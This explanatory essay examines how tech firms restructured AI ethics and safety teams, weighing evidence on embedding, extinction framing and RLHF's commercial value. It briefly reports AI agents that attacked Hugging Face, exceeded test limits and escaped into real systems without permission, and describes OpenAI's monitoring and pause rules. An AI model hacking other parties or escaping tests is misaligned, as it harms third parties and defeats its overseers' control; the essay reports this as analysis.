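If a company divides a team's work by subject, people may understand their own parts but miss a danger that spans several. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were skilled at hacking and also went beyond the limits of their test. Separate groups studying only hacking skill or only obedience might each have found their own results tolerable. A Microsoft employee raised a similar worry in 2023, telling Platformer that closing the Ethics and Society team left a gap in the "holistic design of AI products".

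A central team doesn't guarantee an overview of safety work, though. In April 2025, well before the disputed closure of the Preparedness team, Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* quoted a former OpenAI employee who could never tell what the company had promised on safety, whether it had kept those promises or who was working on them.

Critics also object that embedded reviewers may report to the people whose work they review. A product manager who wants to launch on time has little reason to give a reviewer another month, and may control the reviewer's budget and promotion. In many of the studies Deng and colleagues reviewed, specialists had to fit their checks into timetables and budgets set by developers or product teams, and some had time for only a superficial test for bias. This is a weakness of embedding, but central teams can have it too if they depend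 on a product group's timetable.

The most serious objection to dissolving a central team is that the company may lose its ability to say no. Tom's Guide describes an independent safety team as a counterweight to people whose job is to make a model faster and more capable, and asks who will push back once the two jobs merge. Ethics and Society apparently lacked that power, since Microsoft launched the image tool without adopting the team's two main proposals.

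At OpenAI, the authority to demand protections seems to have belonged to a committee, the Safety Advisory Group, rather than to Preparedness. In April 2025 a spokesperson told Obsolete that the group's leader, Sandhini Agarwal, was in charge of all decisions about which protections were necessary. Agarwal left OpenAI in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), though the group's leadership rotates every year and she may no longer have led it by then. Closing Preparedness would not by itself have removed the power to hold back a model, but it might have left the group with less independent advice.

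### OpenAI merges safety with research

The July merger affected many more people than the closure of Mission Alignment. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the team's seven members had moved to other teams. On 10 July, Wired reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving and that the company's safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, who had been vice president of research and head of alignment, took the new position of vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams before, became interim head of safety systems under her.

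Heidecke had joined in 2021 as a safety analyst and had run safety systems since 2024. His work included alignment and tests for dangerous abilities, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). He left the week OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, which the company said showed worrying forms of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models. Joshua Achiam, the former leader of Mission Alignment, told colleagues that week that he was leaving too.

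Glaese's background suggests that OpenAI gave responsibility for safety to someone with an interest in it. Her new job still contains a conflict, because she is responsible for both research progress and the checks that may slow it. How OpenAI handles disagreements between the two matters a lot, but it has not explained this publicly.

Stan points out that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader. The repetition suggests that the first change either did not last or did not achieve what the company wanted. The second did not go smoothly either. In August, Axios cited a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a messy reorganisation.

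The departures were part of a wider change in management. OpenAI's chief revenue officer and its former chief operating officer also left that summer, as the company prepared to go public. Axios attributed the changes to strategy, and one of its sources called them a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. As with the ethics teams that closed during general layoffs, it is hard to separate the safety leaders' departures from the wider turnover.

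### An ethicist without a successor

Bakalar joined OpenAI in August 2025 after six years at Meta, where she was chief ethicist and worked to build ethical principles into Facebook and Instagram. At OpenAI, she worked mainly on ethical approaches to building models, how people interact with AI and whether machines could be conscious. She left in July 2026 without a public announcement. A person familiar with her role told the Financial Times that she was OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist and that the company had no replacement.

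OpenAI thanked her and said that "AI ethics doesn't live with one owner or team at OpenAI". It said that several research teams dealt with ethical questions as they built models. This resembles what Bakalar had told the conference, but the company she described had a specialist as well as colleagues who shared the responsibility. If the newspaper's source is right, OpenAI now has no such specialist.

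Bakalar declined to comment, so there is no public evidence that she left in protest or that OpenAI pushed her out. Her case also involves only one person, who could not have reviewed everything OpenAI released, and the company had no ethics team to dissolve. But it shows that a company can use the argument for embedding to explain having nobody whose main job is ethics.

### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

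In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness, its team for assessing catastrophic risks, at the end of July, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) repeated the report for The Next Web in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, and the next day added what an OpenAI spokesperson told the site: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

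Both sides accept that senior staff in OpenAI's existing teams now do the work, divided by subject. The newspaper mentioned biological and cyber risks. OpenAI listed cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement. It said the leaders for all of these report to Jain, whom it called "our head of safety". Constantin wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job.

They disagree about whether these people still make up a team. OpenAI's answer named the subjects and the executive above them but did not mention a head of Preparedness. The company had hired one earlier in the year, who was still on staff at the time of the July merger, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also seemed to confirm a change. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic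 AI risks* quotes him as saying the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

OpenAI's denial also has some support. If all the subject leaders report to Jain, she can combine their findings, which partly answers Constantin's concern that no single team sees the whole picture. In August the company was still using its Preparedness Framework to judge the hacking ability of Astra, its next model. But rules can outlast the team that applied them, as Google's ban on AI for weapons did for about a year.

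Public evidence suggests that OpenAI reassigned the team's duties, but it is unclear whether the company kept a group called Preparedness. Whether such a group has its own staff and budget matters more than its name, as does who judges a model's overall risk when the specialists disagree. OpenAI could clear this up by publishing organisation charts from before and after July.

### What 161 studies found

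In a review published in August 2026, Deng and colleagues looked more broadly at how responsible AI work is going inside companies. They started with 45 papers they already knew and searched four computer science databases for more. They also searched databases in other fields, often reading only the first 300 results, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They kept peer-reviewed studies published up to August 2025 that had gathered evidence from people working on AI in industry.

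Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had written papers that qualified for the review. They therefore had some stake in the results, although the review is not flattering to technology companies.

Research found that the work had become more professional. In studies from 2019 to 2022, checks for unfairness often depended on one motivated employee, and some developers came across bias by chance. Studies from 2023 onwards more often describe specialised jobs, regular fairness tests and standard documents. One researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they thought companies had come to take AI ethics more seriously. These changes fit the claim that responsible AI work can become part of ordinary product development.

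Organisational support remained weak. More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies gave responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. People reported too few staff, too little time, and resistance from leaders when addressing a concern might cost money or delay a launch. Some feared that their reviews were turning into box-ticking. Deng and colleagues compare this with how firms responded to American anti-discrimination laws, by setting up personnel procedures that courts accepted as proof of effort even where treatment of employees had not changed. Scholars call this gap between policy and practice decoupling.

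This evidence comes mainly from interviews, which were used in 106 studies with an average of 27 participants. Only three studies reported contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people and question them as they work, and two ran controlled experiments. Interviews are good at revealing obstacles that a company would not advertise, but much worse at showing whether a product became safer, because an employee may not know what would have happened without the review.

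The review also doesn't compare companies that kept a central team with companies that broke one up. It does find that start-ups struggle more to support this work than large companies with dedicated teams. That may favour dedicated teams, but start-ups are also short of money and time. Most of the studies concern older kinds of machine learning rather than generative AI, and Deng and colleagues call for research at frontier labs, including OpenAI, where the pressures may be different. Their findings are therefore a better guide to Microsoft's ethics work than to OpenAI's safety work.

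They recommend combining the two arrangements. They want companies to build responsible AI checks into product reviews, model tests and launch decisions. They also want named people to be responsible for the results, with dedicated staff, a way to escalate concerns and explicit authority over decisions. Moving specialists into product teams meets only half of this standard, and Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI said much more about those moves than about authority over decisions.

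### What would show that the work survived?

Whether the work continues would be easier to judge with figures from the years before and after a reorganisation. They would need to cover how often a specialist's concern led the company to change a product or to delay or cancel a release, how often leaders overruled such concerns, and how much time the company allowed for testing. Staff numbers don't show this, because a company can keep every specialist and stop listening to them.

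The number of delayed releases would, on its own, be a misleading measure of whether embedding works. Delays could be rare because developers fix problems early, as supporters of embedding hope, or because nobody is able to stop a launch. To tell which, researchers would have to count the changes that specialists brought about during design and the serious faults that users or outside testers found after release.

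On 18 August 2026, the day it denied disbanding Preparedness, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which describes one clear example of a delay. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff tested safeguards on smaller runs. It had also extended its monitoring, which used computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models.

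So OpenAI could still slow its own research for safety reasons a few weeks after the merger. This is better evidence than a promise about integration, because the delay was expensive. But the statement does not identify who made the decision. The delay also followed an attack on another company and signs that Astra might have reached the highest level of hacking ability in OpenAI's framework. A company with almost any structure might have paused then. An expensive delay over a concern that nobody outside the company had noticed would be stronger evidence.

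Systematic figures on how often concerns changed releases are much harder to find than single cases. Deng and colleagues organise their findings around awareness, jobs, tools and obstacles, and do not report such figures. Microsoft and OpenAI did not give any when they explained their reorganisations. As Tom's Guide notes, the public doesn't know how often a warning from inside OpenAI has altered a launch.

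OpenAI may soon have some of the data. Under its new monitoring rules, the system alerts safety, security and research staff to a likely breach of an important security boundary. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If OpenAI published the number of alarms and pauses, it would show how often staff stopped a run, but not whether they could stop a launch.

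## Does the way each team framed the problem explain its standing?

The two kinds of team brought their employers different sorts of bad news. Ethics teams reported harm that products were already doing, while safety teams mostly warned about systems that nobody had built yet. Critics of the AI industry argue that executives found the warnings about the future easier to live with, and even useful. Their argument runs as follows:

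1. A finding of present harm names a product, the people it hurts and the company that sells it.
2. Such a finding can cost the company money. Customers may demand changes, and someone suing over discrimination can use it to show that the company knew about the problem.
3. A warning about future systems names no current victim, so nobody can sue over it and no product has to change.
4. The warning also implies that the company's technology is extremely powerful, and that careful people should be the ones to build it.
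5. Executives therefore have a reason to support teams that warn about the future, and to lose patience with teams that document the present.

This describes the two fields fairly well. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics papers have long dealt with injustice and tangible harms, while safety papers mostly try to anticipate risks from AI's abilities. The ethics paper *Gender Shades*, for example, gave error rates for three products already on sale. The dispute is over whether talk of catastrophe benefits companies, and whether executives treat their ethics and safety teams differently as a result.

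### Who gains from talk of extinction?

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Three days later, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) objected in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way. They listed exploited workers and stolen data, synthetic media that reproduce prejudice, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also criticised the phrase "powerful digital minds" because it credits machines with what people have chosen to do, and argued that accountability should lie with the people who build these systems.

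Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, explains the concern about accountability through Helen Nissenbaum's work on how software makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. Many people work on a program, its licence denies liability, and people accept bugs as normal and tend to blame the computer. On this view, talk of machines with their own goals gives people another reason to blame the computer.

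In 2023 industry leaders signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and executives made voluntary promises to the White House. Alex Hanna and Bender call the promises toothless in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They argue that such gestures steer regulators towards imaginary disasters and away from wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers of their wages. According to Horgan's summary of their book *The AI Con*, in *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, they also consider stories of doom a clever form of hype that credits AI with extraordinary powers and casts its makers as the heroes who must control it.

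Gebru, Bender and Hanna think the danger is imaginary, and Hanna and Bender argued that this is because language models cannot reason. That part of their case now looks weak. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that in summer 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from tests and got into real computer systems without permission. But more careful versions of their case rely only on the point that a warning can benefit a company whether or not it is true.

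*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024; first posted in 2023) gives the fullest list of the ways talk of existential risk benefits companies. Such talk is good publicity because it suggests that a company's technology is powerful and sophisticated. It also helps with recruitment by making the work sound important, and it encourages investment. It can shape regulation by giving executives a leading place in the debate, prompting lawmakers to write rules that only large companies can afford to follow, and drawing attention away from existing products and from questions about copyright and surveillance. Well-meaning researchers can therefore help the companies without intending to.

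The paper describes the dispute between the two fields but does not test who benefits. Bristow and colleagues withheld some of their references to protect individuals, so readers can't check all the evidence. They also list whether companies benefit among the disputed points. The claims about regulation are especially hard to test. If strict rules help a large company by burdening its rivals, and weak rules help it by leaving it alone, almost any position it takes on regulation can seem to confirm the argument.

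Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning can be both sincere and advertising. AI companies have to justify enormous investments, so they need to sell something extraordinary. "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails," he writes. Yet the themes he found in more than seventy AI commercials include efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. Companies seem to win over ordinary customers by showing that AI is useful, so if talk of extinction has commercial value, it probably lies more in attracting investors and recruits.

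In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make its model Claude Mythos Preview generally available, because its abilities had increased so much. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute compared this with an old computer-industry marketing strategy that an engineer in the 1970s called "fear, uncertainty, and doubt". The decision could be evidence of real caution, since Anthropic gave up sales by holding the model back, or of marketing, since the announcement told the world how powerful the model was.

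### Sincere warnings and costly demands

The history doesn't support Ball's claim, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, that the fear of extinction is a story "imposed by the AI industry itself". Norbert Wiener, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky all raised the alarm before companies had chatbots to sell. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argued more than two years before ChatGPT that AI could threaten humanity without reaching human-level intelligence. The worry also extended beyond a few enthusiasts. In a survey published in 2018, the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction.

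This is a good answer to the charge that safety researchers made up the danger to please their employers, but a weaker one to the claim that framing explains how the teams fared. A company can profit from a sincere belief by hiring people who already hold it, giving them a team, and neglecting others whose equally sincere beliefs are less convenient.

People who gave up money for their views are a better test, because they put the warning ahead of their own interest. Jacob Coxon gave up his equity when he resigned from Anthropic, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. Coxon was not on a safety team, but Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger's reply may still have advertised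 the power of the technology, but it undercut the idea that careful people have the problem under control.

Safety advocates' demands also matter. The pause letter called for a halt that outsiders could verify, and a government moratorium if the labs refused. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) reproduces the passage in which the letter cites OpenAI in support. OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they added computing power. The letter used this statement to argue for acting immediately, saying "That point is now."

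The statement that Hanna and Bender criticised was much easier for a company to accept than the pause letter. Its single sentence called for reducing the risk of extinction to be "a global priority" and proposed no particular measure. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both signed it (Goudarzi, 2023). The critics' argument fits this statement well but fits the pause letter poorly, because a pause would have hurt the leading labs badly.

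Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the reply to the pause letter, told Reuters that the letter asserted a narrative "that benefits the supporters of FLI", the Future of Life Institute (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute. A pause might well have helped some of OpenAI's competitors, but that is a different claim from saying that talk of catastrophe helps the companies employing the safety teams.

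In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the critics' case as a formal argument and looked for evidence for each premise. They found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused the rise in investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. They also pointed to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk in 2024, partly because it might burden the state's AI companies, but signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes. The catastrophic-risk bill threatened to cost companies money, and it didn't stop lawmakers from addressing current harms.

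Swoboda and colleagues are not neutral, because one of them, Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute. Their comparison of AI companies with tobacco and energy companies is also weak. They note that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the risks of their products, which suggests that frightening people is bad for business. But AI is unusual because evidence that a model is dangerous can also be evidence of its quality. Being deadly doesn't make a cigarette a better product, but a model that can break into computers is also more valuable to people who want to secure them.

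### Does reading about extinction distract people?

If talk of extinction made the public care less about AI's present harms, companies would have another reason to encourage it. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether it has this effect in three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part in more than one. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

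Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups read five news headlines with short introductions, with each group reading about a different topic: existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, or how serious they would be. The third experiment asked all three questions.

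The table shows the effect of reading the headlines about existential risk. Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, some of which would look true by chance, so they also adjusted their results for the number of tests.

| What participants rated | First result | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | up 0.28 | up 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | up 0.18 | up 0.12, not significant after adjustment |
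| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | up 0.36, not significant after adjustment | up 0.07, not significant |
| Seriousness of immediate harm (1 to 10) | down 0.42, just short of significant after adjustment | up 0.11, not significant |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but there was no consistent sign that they made people worry less about present harms. Only the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment suggests such a distraction, and it did not recur in the third, larger experiment. In the second experiment, unlike the third, half the participants were British, and every participant rated one statement per type of risk instead of all of them. These differences could explain the different results, but chance is the simplest explanation.

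In every group of the third experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. A company therefore probably couldn't make the public forget about bias by talking about extinction.

The experiments measured what members of the public thought after reading five headlines, so they can't show why executives kept one team and closed another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result leaves open how institutions set their agendas and spend their money. An executive with a fixed number of jobs to fill has to choose which team gets them, whereas someone filling in a survey can raise one rating without lowering another.

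### Did safety teams lose favour once the danger came closer?

If the critics are right about executives, safety teams should do well while they warn about distant systems and lose favour once their warnings concern current models and release dates.

Some of what happened at OpenAI fits the prediction. Jan Leike resigned in the week the company launched GPT-4o, after reportedly hurried safety tests. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a closer match, because it gave a safety warning the three features that had once distinguished an ethics finding: an existing system, a victim and a company at fault. By early October OpenAI had divided the Preparedness team's work among senior staff and fired two of the researchers who had investigated the attack. OpenAI denies that the firings were related to safety concerns, and the changes to Preparedness were part of a wider merger of safety with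 research. The timing fits the prediction but doesn't establish OpenAI's motive.

OpenAI also responded to the danger by holding back some of its own training, which the critics' argument would not lead us to expect. Huamani reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic suspended some evaluations while they added monitoring and other protections. So a warning about current models slowed the companies' work, and they accepted at least some of the delay.

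The order in which OpenAI closed its teams is harder to reconcile with the argument. Superalignment was the company's most future-focused team. Its work identified no victims and criticized no products, and having such a team showed the public that OpenAI expected to build superhuman AI. By the critics' reasoning, it should have been the team least likely to be closed. OpenAI closed it first, then closed AGI Readiness, which also focused on the future, five months later. When Altman and Greg Brockman answered Leike, they promised more rigorous testing, the part of safety work closest to products.

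Google DeepMind doesn't fit this explanation well either. Its AGI safety team kept growing in 2024 while members led work on the safety framework for models across Google. Working on current models doesn't seem to have hurt the team's standing.

What each team asked for explains these cases better than how soon it expected harm. The Superalignment team worked on a distant problem, but it wanted scarce processors immediately, and executives refused. The 2023 statement on extinction made no specific request, and executives signed it. "Stochastic Parrots" asked developers to collect only as much text as they could document, which would have changed how Google built its largest models. The critics are still partly right, because it is easier to warn about the distant future without asking for anything now, while a finding that a product fails for darker-skinned women comes with an obvious request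 to fix it.

### Ethics work that survived

Plenty of work on present harms survived, including some that embarrassed the company paying for it. Gebru worked for Microsoft when she and Joy Buolamwini published the error rates of its face-analysis product, and the company responded by improving the product. Twitter's earlier management let its ethics team publish findings on photo-cropping. In February 2024, Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate and biased pictures. Sundar Pichai called them "unacceptable" and took the feature offline for further testing. Swoboda and colleagues use this example to show that companies attend to immediate harms when their brands are at stake.

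Only one of the seven ethics-team cases between 2020 and 2024, the removal of Gebru and Mitchell at Google, is known to have started with a dispute over a team's findings. Twitter and Twitch cut their teams in general layoffs. Rumman Chowdhury believed that hostility to "woke" work played a part at Twitter, but that is an objection to the politics of fairness and would apply equally to a warning about future unfairness. At Microsoft, the stated reason was the hurry to release OpenAI's models. The Ethics and Society team's warning about the image generator had named both the product and its likely victims, living artists, but nothing in the published recording connects that warning to the team's closure.

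Even at Google, research of this kind continued after 2021. In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) describes a test she developed during a year-long internship in Google Research's AI ethics department. The test compares a language model's answers with those people in many countries gave to the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. She applied it to PaLM, a 2022 model that preceded Gemini. PaLM's answers on whether people would object to having gay neighbours were closest to those from Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those from the Netherlands.

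This unflattering finding about a named Google model shows that the company did not end such work when it removed Gebru and Mitchell. But one internship is weak evidence of how much influence the department had. And the test appeared in a university thesis four years after the model came out and well after Google had replaced it, too late to delay a launch.

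## Does commercial usefulness explain which teams lasted?

One explanation is that teams lasted if their work helped the company sell something. A fairness researcher who stops a discriminatory feature before launch may spare the company a lawsuit, but nobody can measure that benefit, while the product team sees the delay immediately. Safety researchers face the same difficulty when they try to prevent a catastrophe. But some of them also found a way to make language models much more useful to customers, which gave their employers a reason to pay for the research whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

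### Why ethics work was hard to value

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) examines how ethics staff fared inside technology companies. The researchers interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff, and spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars on the subject. They had approached more than 150 people, but many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. The study therefore records what a willing minority said about their jobs, and the researchers did not watch them at work.

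The interviewees met little open hostility, but product managers controlled the time and money, and leaders set launch dates with investors in mind. One woman recalled the usual answer to her suggestions: "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." A director at a large company said he had never needed its fairness team. He said the company was well managed and such problems rarely came up, but academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

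The results of ethics work also didn't fit the metrics companies used to judge their staff, such as revenue or monthly users. One intern, at a company that depended on user engagement, had to find proof that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by slowing it down. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there. Other interviewees gave engineers tools for measuring fairness, and the engineers asked what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%. Often nobody could say, because neither the law nor the research had settled what counts as fair.

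The same intern had three bosses in three months. Frequent reorganisations did particular damage to ethics staff, who had little authority and relied on people they knew to get things done. When a reorganisation moved those people, the ethics staff had to build new working relationships.

Individuals bore the risk of speaking up. A man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to have to tell teams to cancel a product just before launch, with no protection if they reacted badly. Interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, and many mentioned Timnit Gebru's departure from Google.

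Ali and colleagues see this as decoupling between policy and practice. They also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies whether they had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Of the six who replied, only one had. Six replies from acquaintances are weak evidence, but it is hard to see how a team could show its worth to people who didn't know it existed.

Some ethics staff adapted by changing their vocabulary. One interviewee rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and offered to help them make a better product instead.

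### What persuades a product team

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) examines how well such tactics work. Between February and July 2023, the researchers interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at eight companies, or had done so in the previous three years. Half came from social media companies and half from companies that sell to businesses. Ahlawat and colleagues left out lawyers, policy staff and researchers who had no contact with products, so nearly everyone they interviewed had tried to get a product changed.

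Participants reported that three arguments worked. The strongest was that the law required a change. One participant said that if a single lawyer called something a legal requirement, that would override any amount of disagreement from executives. The second was that a change would improve the product. At social media companies, for example, ethics staff looked for ways to treat users more equally that would also keep people on the platform. The third was that the company had to respond to a crisis. Ethics staff briefly had much more freedom to change a product when it had embarrassed the company or when an election was near. One engineer turned an emergency measure for sorting sensitive posts into a longer project.

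Work that fitted none of these arguments rarely went ahead. A product manager on an ethics team said that if fairness carried no legal risk and made the product perform much worse, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road today". An engineer wanted to show people better material about local civic life, but the product's team doubted that such a small part of its content would help it meet its targets. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", which recalls the "minimum viable product", the most basic version a company will release.

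They also found that measuring a problem was much easier than getting anyone to fix it. Measurement requires little from a product team, while a fix may require removing a feature or delaying a launch. At a company with well-developed ethics rules, a scientist brought in to reduce the risks of a major product learned that the team would ship it in three months and that "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

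Being useful did not make these jobs secure. Several participants lost theirs before the study began or after their interviews, and one thought such teams' work could be "wiped out overnight". These accounts again come only from people who agreed to talk, all in one country. Most research on the subject is also geographically narrow. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, about 80% included participants from the United States, and only nine included anyone from Asia.

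### A warning about Microsoft's brand

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team made a business argument of this kind in its 2022 memo about Bing Image Creator. According to Platformer, the team went beyond the injustice to living artists whom the tool imitated, and warned that their complaints and the bad publicity posed a risk "significant enough to require redress before it damages Microsoft's brand".

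The memo raised two further problems that could interest a company's lawyers. OpenAI, whose image model the tool used, had promised users full ownership of the pictures they made, and the team thought this was ethically suspect if a picture reproduced someone else's work. The team also thought few artists had agreed to let anyone train a model on their work. In February 2023 the photo agency Getty Images sued over this second problem, accusing Stability AI, which makes a similar image generator, of using more than 12 million of its images without permission.

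The team did nearly everything right by the standards of Ahlawat and colleagues' participants. It named a product about to launch, a threat to the company's reputation and a plausible legal problem, and it proposed remedies. Yet employees say Microsoft adopted neither of the two main remedies. Microsoft says that it changed the tool in response and that the memo also led to further work by its responsible AI staff. It isn't publicly clear what the changes were, so we can't tell whether they addressed the imitation of artists or something easier to fix.

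Microsoft broke up most of the team in October 2022, the same month it launched the tool. Even if the memo improved the product, as the company says, being useful did not protect the team that wrote it.

One reason may be that the team offered to prevent a loss while Microsoft was pursuing a very large gain. When it relaunched its Bing search engine with OpenAI's technology a few months later, Microsoft told investors that every percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year. No one could put a comparable figure on artists' anger. Another possible reason is that a company can keep a memo's advice after closing the team that wrote it. Platformer points out that written warnings can also be a liability if they come to light in a lawsuit. A single memo isn't enough to show which of these reasons mattered at Microsoft, if any did. But it is a clear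 counterexample to the idea that ethics teams could have saved themselves by talking more about the business.

### How alignment research became a product

OpenAI's alignment researchers had something better to offer than the prevention of a loss. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word on a web page, which is a different task from doing what a user asks. It often ignored instructions, made things up or produced offensive text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI's alignment team used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to correct this. They hired about 40 contractors and proceeded in three steps:

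1. The contractors wrote good answers to a range of prompts, many of which came from OpenAI's customers. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. For another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to give any answer a score.
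3. The first model then practised on 31,000 prompts without human help. The reward model scored each answer, and the training adjusted the first model so that it would score higher. A penalty kept it from straying too far from the model produced in the first step, because otherwise it might have learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

If the reward model in the second step scores one answer *d* points higher than another, it predicts that a contractor will prefer the higher-scoring answer with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)). Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the chance to 73%, and a two-point lead to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible. Ranking is an efficient way to collect those choices, since putting nine answers in order settles 36 comparisons.

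OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT. When InstructGPT and the original GPT-3 both had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with only 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks where the model was supposed to use only the text it was given, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

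The technique made the model more helpful and more truthful, which customers would notice, but it did little to reduce bias, the main concern of many ethics teams. InstructGPT did not do significantly better than GPT-3 on either of two standard tests of social bias.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022) announced that the InstructGPT models had become the default for customers who built on the company's technology. OpenAI had funded alignment research for several years, but this was the first time it had applied that research to a product. Training the models to follow instructions had made them worse at some other tasks, an effect OpenAI called an "alignment tax". The company expected few people to adopt safety techniques that made models worse at things they cared about. The researchers largely removed the tax by mixing some of GPT-3's original training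 text into the third step of training.

The technique also required few resources. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (August 2022) reports that it used less than 2% of the computing power of GPT-3's original training, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback. Customers on average preferred the new models, although some found them less creative.

People concerned about AI safety have argued over how much money this research made for the industry. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* is a post by Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI. In the comments, a critic argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT's release in November 2022 had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved, that ChatGPT was far easier for the public to use, and that imitating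 good conversations, as in the first step above, would have worked about as well. The critic later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so badly in early 2023 that he thought it commercially unviable. Microsoft had apparently trained it without RLHF, though this was an outsider's guess.

If Christiano is right, alignment research was less commercially valuable than is generally believed, but OpenAI was already using it in its main product ten months before ChatGPT. None of the ethics teams that companies closed between 2020 and 2023 is known to have produced anything that customers preferred as clearly.

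### Safety researchers at work on Gemini

Google DeepMind's AGI safety team has moved in the same direction more recently. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) write that the team now concentrates more on "landing things in production", meaning getting its work into the systems Google runs. The team used to avoid working on Gemini's current priorities because that work took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future dangers. Some members now work closely with the Gemini teams on the later stages of training, which shape how the model behaves.

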